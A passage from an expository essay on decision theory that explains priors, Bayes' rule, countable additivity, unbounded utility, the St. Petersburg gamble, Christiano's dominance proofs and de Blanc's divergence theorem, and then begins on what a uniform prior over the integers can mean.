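# What a prior means when utility is unbounded and the prior is uniform over the integers

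## What is a prior, and what does a decision-maker need from it?

In decision theory and Bayesian statistics, a prior is the weighting a person gives to different possibilities before seeing new evidence. A doctor, for example, has a prior over diagnoses before the blood test comes back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay contained the two core ideas of the Bayesian approach: degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and new evidence should change them by one fixed procedure. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage connected degrees of belief with choice, and since then priors have been part of the theory of how to act as much as the theory of what to believe.

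For most problems the prior is an ordinary probability distribution. People argue about where its numbers should come from, but not about what kind of thing it is. That changes when we assume that there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome could be, or that every integer is equally likely, because neither assumption fits easily into the standard mathematics.

### From states to Bayes' rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works with the example of someone who is about to go for a long walk and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The *states* are the ways the world might be that the walker cannot control: it rains, or it does not. An *event* is any set of states. (With two states there is little difference, but on the roll of a die "an even number" is an event that contains three states.) An *act* is something the walker can do,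 and an act together with a state fixes an *outcome*. The walker gives rain a *probability* of 0.6, and gives each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is:

| | rain (0.6) | no rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state counting in proportion to its probability. In symbols, where P(s) is the probability of state s and U(A, s) is the utility of doing A in that state,

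EU(A) = Σ P(s) · U(A, s).

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to expected utility theory, the walker should choose the act with the higher expected utility, which is taking the umbrella.

The utilities have to carry more information than a ranking. If the walker keeps the same order of preference but scores the outcomes 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. The spacing between the numbers measures how a person trades a chance of one outcome against a chance of another. In an example from Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023), if one outcome scores 6 and another scores 3, a 25% chance of the first is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the second, provided the rest of the probability in both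 cases goes to an outcome that scores 0. The zero point and the unit are free choices, as they are for temperature, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act is best.

Now let the walker look out of the window at breakfast and see a clear sky. Suppose that 20% of rainy days begin with a clear sky and 70% of dry days do. Before looking, the walker gave "clear, then rain" a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and "clear, then dry" a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The clear sky rules out everything else. What remains adds up to 0.40, so the walker divides both numbers by 0.40 to make them add up to 1 again, and arrives at 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. This is *Bayes' rule*. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

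P(H given E) = P(E given H) · P(H) / P(E).

The new probabilities are the *posterior*. With them, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and taking it is worth 5, so the walker leaves it. The rule divides by P(E), so P(E) must not be 0. This condition causes no problem here, but it will later.

### Three jobs

The walker's prior is a list of four numbers: 0.12 for clear and rain, 0.48 for cloudy and rain, 0.28 for clear and dry, and 0.12 for cloudy and dry. The walker used it to do the three jobs of a prior, which are to give probabilities to events (such as 0.6 to rain), values to gambles (such as the walker's acts), and posteriors after evidence (such as a look out of the window).

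A *gamble* here is any rule that assigns a payoff in utility to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home is the gamble that pays 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. De Finetti used gambles to motivate both probability and expectation, as *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) recounts. An event can be treated as the gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of that gamble is the event's probability (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for rain), so anyone who can value all gambles also has the probabilities of all events. It is less obvious whether the values of gambles can be recovered from the probabilities of events.

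In the finite case, the three jobs fit together so closely that they hardly look separate. The gamble of leaving the umbrella is worth 7 after a clear sky, which has probability 0.4. After a cloudy sky, which has probability 0.6, the chance of rain rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 and the gamble is worth 2. The average of these two values is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4, which is what the gamble was worth before the walker looked, so the walker cannot expect in advance that the evidence will raise or lower the value on average. Looking is still useful, because someone who checks the sky and then picks the better act can expect 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8, against 5 for someone who decides without looking.

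With infinitely many states, the sum has infinitely many terms instead of two. It may be infinite, or its total may depend on the order in which the terms are added. Two assumptions together rule this out. The first is that the prior is *proper*, meaning that the weights of the separate states add up to 1. The second is that utility is *bounded*, meaning that there is a number B that no payoff exceeds in absolute value. The absolute values of the terms P(s) · U(s) then add up to at most B times the sum of the weights, which is B, so the original sum has a definite total that doesn't depend on the order of the terms.

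If the evidence E has positive probability, Bayes' rule turns a proper prior into a proper posterior, and B still bounds the payoffs. With bounded payoffs, a single proper prior therefore gives a probability for every event, a value for every gamble, and a posterior for every piece of evidence with positive probability.

No single gamble requires utility to be bounded. The web essay *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives a short argument that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose that the sum of probability times the absolute value of utility is finite for some gamble. Learning E can multiply the probability of any state by at most 1/P(E), so the sum after learning E is at most 1/P(E) times the sum before, and it is still finite. A person with unbounded utilities may thus face a particular gamble whose expected utility stays finite after they learn E. A bound on utility guarantees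 this for all gambles, under any proper prior.

### Finite and countable additivity

The walker used *finite additivity* when adding 0.12 and 0.28 to get the probability of a clear sky. Under this rule, if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Applying the rule repeatedly extends it to any finite number of such events.

The usual defence of this rule is that breaking it exposes a bettor to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has a degree of belief of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and who will pay for bets accordingly. This person pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person spends $105 to receive $100. As Liu (2020) explains in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation,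 and Conceptual Realism*, de Finetti proved that a bettor can avoid every sure loss from a finite collection of bets if and only if the betting rates form a finitely additive probability.

*Countable additivity* is the same rule for an endless sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, no two of which can happen together:

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

Countable additivity has been part of textbook probability since Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands tails. The number of tosses is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and n with probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1. By countable additivity, the probability that the number is even is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. The probabilities of the single integers determine the probability of every set of integers in the same way.

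But these weights are very unequal, with more than 99.9% of the probability on the first ten integers. A person who has no reason to favour any integer over another might well want a prior that treats them all alike. The standard example is a fair lottery with one ticket for each positive integer. (It is usually named after de Finetti, although Norton, in *The Infinite Lottery*, could find only "an integer chosen at random" in de Finetti's own writing. Norton notes that Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, called it the "de Finetti lottery".) A short proof shows that no countably additive probability can describe such a draw.

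Let c be the probability that each integer receives. If c is greater than 0, say one in a thousand, then by finite additivity any 1,001 integers have a total probability of 1.001, which is impossible. The same happens for every positive c if we take more than 1/c integers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* uses this step to show that finite additivity is enough to force c = 0. Countable additivity then rules out c = 0 as well. Since the integers can be listed (0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …), the probability that the draw yields some integer must be 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, but it also has to be 1. In Norton's version, which uses countable additivity for both cases, equal weights add up to either infinity or 0.

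A uniform prior over the integers cannot satisfy all the standard axioms of probability. One option is to give up countable additivity and keep a finitely additive probability that is 0 on each integer and 1 on all of them together. Schirokauer and Kadane, in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, compare three notions of "uniform" for such probabilities. Another option is to put weight 1 on every integer and accept an infinite total, which gives an *improper* prior. Whether a rational person may do without countable additivity is still disputed, and Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) is a recent contribution.

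Either choice causes problems for the calculations that worked for the umbrella. If every integer has probability 0, the weighted sum is 0 for every gamble, even one that always pays 1. And if the walker learns that the winning ticket is number 7, applying Bayes' rule means dividing by 0. If every integer has weight 1 instead, the gamble that always pays 1 has infinite value. Anyone who adopts such a prior therefore needs new rules for valuing gambles and learning from evidence, though these problems don't prove that the prior is useless.

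### Bounded and unbounded utility

Utility is bounded if the utilities of all outcomes lie between a fixed, finite floor and ceiling. It is *unbounded* if either limit is missing. Utilities in the umbrella problem lie between 0 and 10, so they are bounded, as they are in any problem with finitely many outcomes. Changing the unit or the zero point cannot make bounded utility unbounded, or the reverse, so boundedness depends on a person's values and not on the choice of scale.

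Utility can be unbounded even if every outcome has finite utility, and Goodsell distinguishes this from having an outcome of *infinite* utility. Any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is worth more than one unit of utility for certain. If utility is merely unbounded, then for any chance, however small, there is some outcome good enough to make that chance of it worth more than one unit. The outcome has to be better as the chance shrinks, but its utility is always finite.

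Years of life and numbers of people make a better case for unbounded utility than money does. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. But suppose someone thinks that a hundred happy years are worth twice as much as fifty, or that saving two hundred people is twice as good as saving one hundred. If they also see no limit in principle to how many years or people there could be, their utility function is unbounded. Utility can be unbounded even with diminishing returns. Goodsell observes that if value grew only with the square root of the number of happy lives, so that a hundred times as many lives were worth ten times as much, it would still exceed any finite bound.

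Goodsell also presents an argument, due to the philosopher Vann McGee, against putting a ceiling on the value of lives. If there is a ceiling, then for some large n, a world with n happy lives is so close to it that further lives add almost nothing. Suppose two options depend on a fair coin. Under *Chocolate*, heads gives a world with one happy person who receives an extra chocolate bar, and tails gives a world where 100n people are born, n of them live happily and the rest die painlessly as babies. Under *No Chocolate*, heads gives the same one-person world without the bar, and tails gives a world where all 100n live happily. Let the bar be worth 1 unit. Because of the ceiling, the other 99n happy lives add at most some tiny amount ε. Chocolate therefore gains 1/2 in expectation and loses at most ε/2, so it is the better option under expected utility theory, a verdict Goodsell finds ridiculous.

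This is a strong case against a ceiling on utility, but having no ceiling also has a drawback. If utility has no upper limit, then some outcome is so good that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, with human extinction as the alternative, is better than the certainty that humanity flourishes. The same holds for a chance of one in a trillion trillion. Goodsell grants that this may look implausible too. Savage preferred a ceiling, and so, more recently, do Jeff Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Richard Jeffrey, instead let outcomes be arbitrarily good but required the outcomes of any single gamble to have bounded utility.

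### Averages without a ceiling

In the phrase "a diffuse mean on the integers", a "mean" is a rule for averaging rather than a number. It assigns a value to every bounded gamble on the integers. The rule must be linear, so that the value of two gambles together is the sum of their values and doubling every payoff doubles the value. It must never give a negative value to a gamble that never pays less than 0, and it must give the value 1 to the gamble that always pays 1. *The mean* (2012) similarly gives axioms for the mean of a finite set, as used in everyday statistics, before introducing any probability measure. Expected utility under the coin-tossing weights above is a mean in this sense. A *diffuse* mean gives the value 0 to every gamble that pays 1 on a single integer and 0 elsewhere, so changing the payoff on one integer does not change the average.

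The definition of a mean covers only bounded gambles, so it assigns no value to the gamble that yields n units of utility if the integer is n. A person with unbounded utility can face that gamble. There are three cases to consider: an ordinary countably additive prior with unbounded utility, a uniform prior over the integers with bounded utility, and a uniform prior over the integers with unbounded utility. In each case, can the prior still give probabilities to events, values to gambles and posteriors after evidence? If not, which of these can it still give?

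## What goes wrong with unbounded utility when the prior is an ordinary probability?

A countably additive prior with total mass 1 gives a probability to every event and a posterior after any evidence with positive probability. These probabilities don't depend on utilities, so unbounded utility can cause problems only when we assign values to gambles.

### Two gambles on a coin

In the *St. Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ units of utility. Each n contributes 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, or infinity. Yet the payoff is always finite and usually small. Half the time it is 2, and the chance of more than 1,000 is only 1 in 512.

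The original version of the gamble paid out money, and it stops being a problem if each extra ducat matters less than the last. That reply doesn't work when the prizes are amounts of utility. Anyone whose utility has no upper limit can face such a gamble. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to Menger in 1934.

A different problem arises when payoffs can be both very good and very bad. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives the example of a gamble that pays (−2)ⁿ/n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The payoffs are −2, 2, −8/3, 4 and so on, and their contributions to the expected utility are

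−1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − …

In this order, the total approaches −ln 2, or about −0.69. If we instead repeatedly take one loss and then four gains, the total approaches 0, although every term still appears exactly once. The first loss is −1 and the first four gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8, which brings the total to about 0.04. The next loss is −1/3 and the next four gains run from 1/10 to 1/16, which brings it to about 0.03. We can reach any total we like, because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses alone. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then a loss, then more gains until it passes 100 again, and so on. Because the terms shrink toward 0, the total approaches 100. A sum is *conditionally convergent* if it converges in some orders but the result depends on the order.

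Expected utility is an average over states, and its definition does not put them in any order, though the order of the tosses may seem the natural one to use. If the same probabilities and payoffs belonged to the possible colours of a ball, no order would seem natural.

One condition excludes both gambles: the sum of probability times the absolute value of utility must be finite.

Σ P(s) · |U(s)| < ∞

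This condition is called *absolute convergence*, and a utility function that satisfies it is *integrable* with respect to the prior. Neither gamble satisfies it, the second because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. When the condition holds, the expected utility is finite and is the same in whatever order the terms are added.

The condition also still holds after learning evidence E, because E can multiply this sum by at most 1/P(E). For example, a coin gamble that pays 1.5ⁿ if it lasts n tosses has unlimited payoffs, but its expected utility is 3/4 + 9/16 + 27/64 + …, which is 3. Suppose the player learns that the game lasted more than ten tosses, which had a probability of 1/1024. The expected utility rises to about 173, well below the bound of 3 × 1024 = 3072.

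Finite mixtures of integrable gambles are also integrable. For example, the sum for a coin flip between two of them is the average of their two sums. But a mixture that includes a non-integrable gamble with any positive probability is not integrable. A one-in-a-billion chance of the St. Petersburg gamble adds a billionth of a unit to the sum infinitely many times, so the sum is still infinite.

### Can the St. Petersburg gamble simply be worth infinity?

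In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that every price for the St. Petersburg gamble is too low or too high. They imagine Lin, who values money linearly and is bidding for a ticket to the gamble, with the payoffs in dollars. If the gamble stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when the coin took longer, the ticket would be worth n dollars to her. The full gamble never pays less than this shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. Any finite price is therefore too low. But if Lin already owned something better than any finite sum of money, she should not swap it for the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum.

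Adding more infinite numbers doesn't help. Whatever value we assigned to the ticket, having that value for certain would be either worse or better than having the ticket.

Suppose Lin wins the auction and holds ticket A. A stranger offers her ticket B, for a separate game with its own coin, plus $100, in exchange for A. The ride there and back costs $50, so the trip looks worthwhile. On the doorstep she learns that game B ended on the fourth toss and ticket B pays $16. Ticket A is still unplayed and worth more to her than $116, so she goes home with A. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she was bound to lose the $50 she could have kept by staying at home.

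Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. The principle applies to any division of the possibilities into finitely or countably many events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which must happen. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better given some event, it must be strictly better overall. Lin prefers B to A given any particular result of game A, and A to B given any particular result of game B. Under the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

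With finitely many events, this is essentially Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a standard part of decision theory. Russell and Isaacs point out that two of the best arguments for Savage's version carry over to infinitely many events. People who violate the principle can end up following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another they could have followed. They will also pay to avoid free information. A look at the sky could only help the walker with the umbrella, but Lin would do better, by her own standards, to commit to the swap before checking her phone.

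Some philosophers don't think that losing out over a series of choices shows irrationality. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne compared a person's successive selves to different players in a game, who can each choose sensibly and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would also undermine the same argument for Savage's finite principle. Their answer doesn't work against someone who rejects both principles, but it makes it hard to accept the finite principle on these grounds and excuse Lin merely because her case is infinite.

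### Contradictions without utility numbers

Lin's story begins with someone who takes expected values. In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave a proof that does not assume a utility function at all. It starts from a relation "worse than" between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Some lotteries may be incomparable, and the relation need not even be transitive. Christiano showed that it cannot meet these conditions together:

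- *Antisymmetry*: no two lotteries are each worse than the other. In particular, no lottery is worse than itself.
- *Unbounded utilities*: there is a baseline outcome Z and an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that each X is worse than a coin flip between Z and the next X. Z is also worse than a coin flip between Z and X₁.
- *Dominance*: if we replace every part of a lottery by something better, the whole lottery becomes better, even when it has infinitely many parts.

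The second condition holds if Z has utility 0 and each Xₖ has utility 3ᵏ. For example, X₁ is then worth 3, and a coin flip between Z and X₂ is worth 4.5.

Let L be the lottery that gives Z with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each prize by the coin flip that is better than it:

| probability | prize in L | better replacement |
|---|---|---|
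| 1/2 | Z | Z or X₁, on a coin flip |
| 1/4 | X₁ | Z or X₂, on a coin flip |
| 1/8 | X₂ | Z or X₃, on a coin flip |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, the new lottery is better than L. But it has the same probabilities as L. Half of each row's probability goes to Z, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. X₁ gets half of the first row's probability, or 1/4, X₂ gets half of the second's, or 1/8, and so on. The new lottery is therefore L, so dominance implies that L is better than itself.

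Christiano's later version of the proof also rules out giving up this strict form of dominance and treating all lotteries with infinite expectations as equally good. It needs only weak dominance, which says that replacing parts of a lottery with things at least as good never makes the whole worse. But it also assumes transitivity, and that a mixture of a worse and a better lottery always falls strictly between them. Suppose someone has played the St. Petersburg gamble and may swap the result for a half chance of a fresh ticket. The half chance is better than any finite result, so they should always want to swap. Weak dominance then implies that a half chance of a ticket is at least as good as a whole ticket, while the assumption about mixtures implies that it is worse.

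If outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, even weaker assumptions lead to a contradiction. It is enough to assume transitivity and that a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as some outcome is itself at least as good as that outcome, and the same for "no better than". Christiano's example, written with numbers, is a lottery that pays 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

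We can first pair each gain with the loss that follows it. Each gain is twice as likely as its loss, so the pair 1 and −2 is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. Every later pair, such as 7 and −14, is also worth 0. The lottery is a mixture of pairs worth 0, so it is no better than getting 0 for certain.

Next we leave the 1 by itself and pair each loss with the gain that follows it. The pair −2 and 7 is worth 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 7 = 1, and the pair −14 and 31 is also worth 1. The lottery is now a mixture of parts worth 1, so it is at least as good as 1 for certain. Its value depends on the grouping, much as the value of the conditionally convergent gamble depended on the order, but each step of this proof averages at most two payoffs, so it never adds up an infinite series.

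Beckstead and Thomas raise the same problem in a different way. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

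Anyone who finds this final ticket worse than the first must refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call it *timid* to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. They call it *reckless* to hold that, for any guaranteed payoff, a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff is better. Under expected utility theory, a person is reckless exactly when the utility of finite payoffs has no upper bound.

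Recklessness leads back to the St. Petersburg gamble even without expected utility theory. Given any payoff x₀, a reckless person can find a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, then a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n, is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. So the gamble is better than every one of its outcomes. If a prospect that is better than every outcome of another prospect must be better than that prospect, the gamble is better than itself. Replacing expected utility with another reckless rule therefore doesn't avoid the conflict.

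### Giving up some lotteries instead

The main reply to these arguments is that unbounded utility causes trouble only when combined with a lottery for which it is not integrable. Someone who values lotteries by their expected utility can say that a rational person's beliefs only ever generate integrable lotteries. Lottery L above, with utilities of 3ᵏ, is not integrable.

This is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives utilities from preferences but covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The web essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that an agent could value every individual outcome at 0, value some infinite lottery over those outcomes at 1, and still obey all the axioms. Using expected utility for infinite lotteries is therefore a further assumption, and so is treating every countable mixture of admissible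 lotteries as admissible.

The restriction also causes few problems for the lotteries it allows. Integrable lotteries remain integrable under finite mixtures and under conditioning on events of positive probability. Even dominance over countable mixtures holds whenever the mixtures are integrable, because the value of each mixture is then the weighted sum of the values of its parts, regardless of the order of summation.

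It is harder to justify assuming that a person's beliefs will stay within those limits. Thinking that a St. Petersburg-like distribution is unlikely does not help, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of it makes the expected utility infinite. Someone who values lives linearly would have to be certain that no such distribution describes the number of people who will ever live. A stricter rule allows each lottery only finitely many outcomes, which removes the infinite sums. But a parent's decision about how to raise a child can affect what the child does in any of infinitely many later situations, so it is not obvious that real choices obey this rule either.

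For any utility function U, we can construct a prior that makes expected utility finite. We number the states 1, 2, 3, … and give state n a weight of 1/2ⁿ divided by 1 + |U(n)|. The weight times the absolute utility is then less than 1/2ⁿ, so the sum is finite, and it remains finite when we rescale the weights to add up to 1. But these probabilities depend on the utilities. Two people with the same evidence but different values would have to assign different probabilities to the same states, and a person who came to care more about some outcome would have to think it less likely.

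### De Blanc's theorem

Some people want to fix a prior before they consider utilities. A *universal prior*, an idea that dates to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, gives positive probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. A theorem in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, rules out unbounded computable utility for any prior of this kind.

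In the theorem, the environment is an unknown function that returns a natural number for each natural number someone feeds into it. The person has tested finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of trying an untested input k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

1. The hypotheses include every computable function that is defined for all inputs and agrees with the results so far.
2. Each of these functions has positive probability. There is also a computable rule that takes the number of any program for such a function and gives a positive lower bound on the function's probability. The prior itself need not be computable.
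3. The utility of the output is unbounded, and its absolute value never falls below that of some unbounded computable function. Every unbounded computable utility function qualifies, because it can serve as its own lower bound.

Under these assumptions, the sum of probability times utility does not converge for any untested input. So for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if utility is bounded.

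The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for input k, ignoring programs that never stop. B is not computable, and it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc converts each program that stops into a hypothesis that repeats the known results on tested inputs. On all other inputs, the hypothesis returns a number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's own output. At least one of the hypotheses built from the first j programs therefore has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. The conversion is computable, so by the second assumption the probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound. It follows that infinitely many hypotheses have a utility whose absolute value is larger than 1 divided by their probability,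 and each of these contributes a term of absolute value at least 1 to the sum.

No reordering can make such a sum converge. More evidence doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for any finite set of tested inputs. In the St. Petersburg gamble, by contrast, learning that the game ended within twenty tosses would make the expected utility finite.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If that utility is unbounded above in a way that a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in such a way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

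The result depends heavily on the second assumption. A prior that penalises each hypothesis for its stakes, like the one constructed above, would generally violate it. To calculate the penalty, we would have to run the program and see how much utility it leads to, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Anyone who combines unbounded computable utility with finite expectations must therefore give some computable hypotheses no probability at all, or let the probabilities fall below every positive computable bound. De Blanc mentions the first option, which he describes as using a smaller hypothesis space.

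He also considers an uncomputable utility function, in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. It is an exception to the divergence, though it hardly describes what people value. The later theorem also doesn't cover utility that depends on something other than perceptions, so the expectation of such a utility has to be checked case by case.

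More recent work on universal priors with general utilities avoids the theorem without overturning it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, by replacing its sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of an infinite history determines its utility as closely as one likes. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, the space of infinite histories is compact. A continuous function on a compact space is bounded, so the agent's utility function is bounded and de Blanc's assumptions do not hold for it.

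Wyeth and Hutter require continuity for a different reason. Without it, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can claim a single reward at any time t, and the reward is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should claim it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. Utility here is bounded, so a bound keeps expected utilities finite but does not guarantee that a best option exists.

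Some programs in their prior stop producing predictions partway through a history, so the probabilities of the continuations add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. For the second interpretation, they use a pessimistic kind of average called the Choquet integral. It is finite for all bounded utilities but can still be infinite for unbounded ones, so using it does not solve the problem.

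### What the other replies cost

A bound on utility prevents all of these failures under every proper prior, and Savage's axioms require such a bound. But Beckstead and Thomas describe a drawback besides the loss of the devil's trades. In their example, the historians of a utopia have good evidence that life was wonderful in the past, but can't completely rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. One policy modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good. Another gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, total value is already close to its upper bound, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy can therefore have higher expected utility, even though it almost certainly helps nobody.

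Giving up the upper bound on utility does not secure the natural principle that events beyond anyone's influence should never affect such a comparison. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about dependence on remote parts of space and time. He finds that the separability principle behind it is inconsistent with fanaticism, a view very close to recklessness.

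The Countable Sure Thing Principle also doesn't strictly require a numerical bound. Russell and Isaacs show that a close relative of the principle implies what they call *Limitedness*: there is no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Limitedness permits some infinite values. Suppose that Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home, and prefers any increase in the chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of the park. The aquarium is then infinitely better than the park for her, yet her preferences satisfy Limitedness. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, represents preferences of this general kind by sequences of bounded numbers, compared entry by entry like words in a dictionary. But someone who thinks that saving twice as many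 lives is always twice as good can't accept Limitedness, because saving 1, 2, 4, 8, … lives would then be a sequence of the kind it forbids.

Others keep unbounded utility and weaken the rule for comparing gambles. They prefer a gamble that *stochastically dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some level. By this rule, the "Petrograd" gamble, which always pays one unit more than St. Petersburg, is better, although both have infinite expected utility. Lin's tickets A and B are equally good before either game is played. This view is consistent, but it requires giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It also assumes that gambles with the same probabilities for the same payoffs have the same value, which is open to dispute. On its own, the rule also cannot rank most choices. For example, it cannot rank the St.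 Petersburg gamble against 10 units for certain, because the gamble is less likely to reach 10 but more likely to reach 16.

Another possible reply is that some options can't be compared. Russell and Isaacs assume that any two options can be, and someone who rejects this assumption can say that ticket A and ticket B plus $50 are incomparable. But Christiano's proofs don't use that assumption, so incomplete preferences still have to violate one of his conditions, most plausibly dominance. Someone who goes further and treats all infinitely valuable prospects as incomparable can no longer say that adding a unit of utility in every state makes such a prospect better.

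The web essay *Utility need not be bounded* alters Savage's axioms to allow acts and outcomes of unbounded utility, but a person still needs to know which utility functions have finite expected utility under which priors. Under the coin prior, payoffs of 1.5ⁿ have a finite expected utility and payoffs of 2ⁿ do not. If the probability of n were 2/3ⁿ instead, payoffs of 2ⁿ would have an expected utility of 4, but payoffs of 3ⁿ would have an infinite one. Under every proper prior that gives positive probability to infinitely many states, only some unbounded utility functions have finite expected utility. A person with unbounded utility who wants to compare gambles by their expected utilities therefore has to choose the prior and the utility function together, whereas a person with bounded utility can choose the prior on the evidence and the utility function by asking what matters, without checking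 one against the other.

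## What can "a uniform prior over the integers" mean?

Every proper prior over the integers gives some of them more probability than others. Kadane and O'Hagan (1995), in *Using Finitely Additive Probability*, consider a computer scientist who wants a prior that doesn't. She asks for the probability that a random integer has some property, such as being even, being prime, or beginning with the digit 1. By "random" she means that every integer, no matter how large, has the same probability.

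There are at least four ways to make her question precise. She could give every integer the same weight, count how often the property occurs, extend those counts to a finitely additive probability for every set, or give every integer the same infinitely small probability. It is easiest to start with the positive integers and bring in the negative ones later.

### Equal weights

The weights in the improper prior that puts 1 on every integer are not probabilities, but we can still compare sets by the ratios of their weights. The set {1, 2, 3} has three times the weight of {7}. If the scientist learns that her integer lies between 1 and 10, each of those ten integers has a tenth of the remaining weight. Multiplying every weight by 5 changes none of these ratios, so statisticians treat weight 1 and weight 5 as the same prior. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021) point out in *Improper versus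 finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* that, with this convention, only one countably additive measure gives each integer a finite weight and stays the same when we shift every integer by the same amount.

Of the four approaches, only equal weights lead to a unique prior, but the scientist can't use them to work out how probable an even number is. The even numbers, the multiples of 1,000 and the integers as a whole all have infinite weight, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Statisticians use these weights because evidence can sometimes turn them into ordinary probabilities, but before the evidence comes in, she can only use them to compare finite sets.

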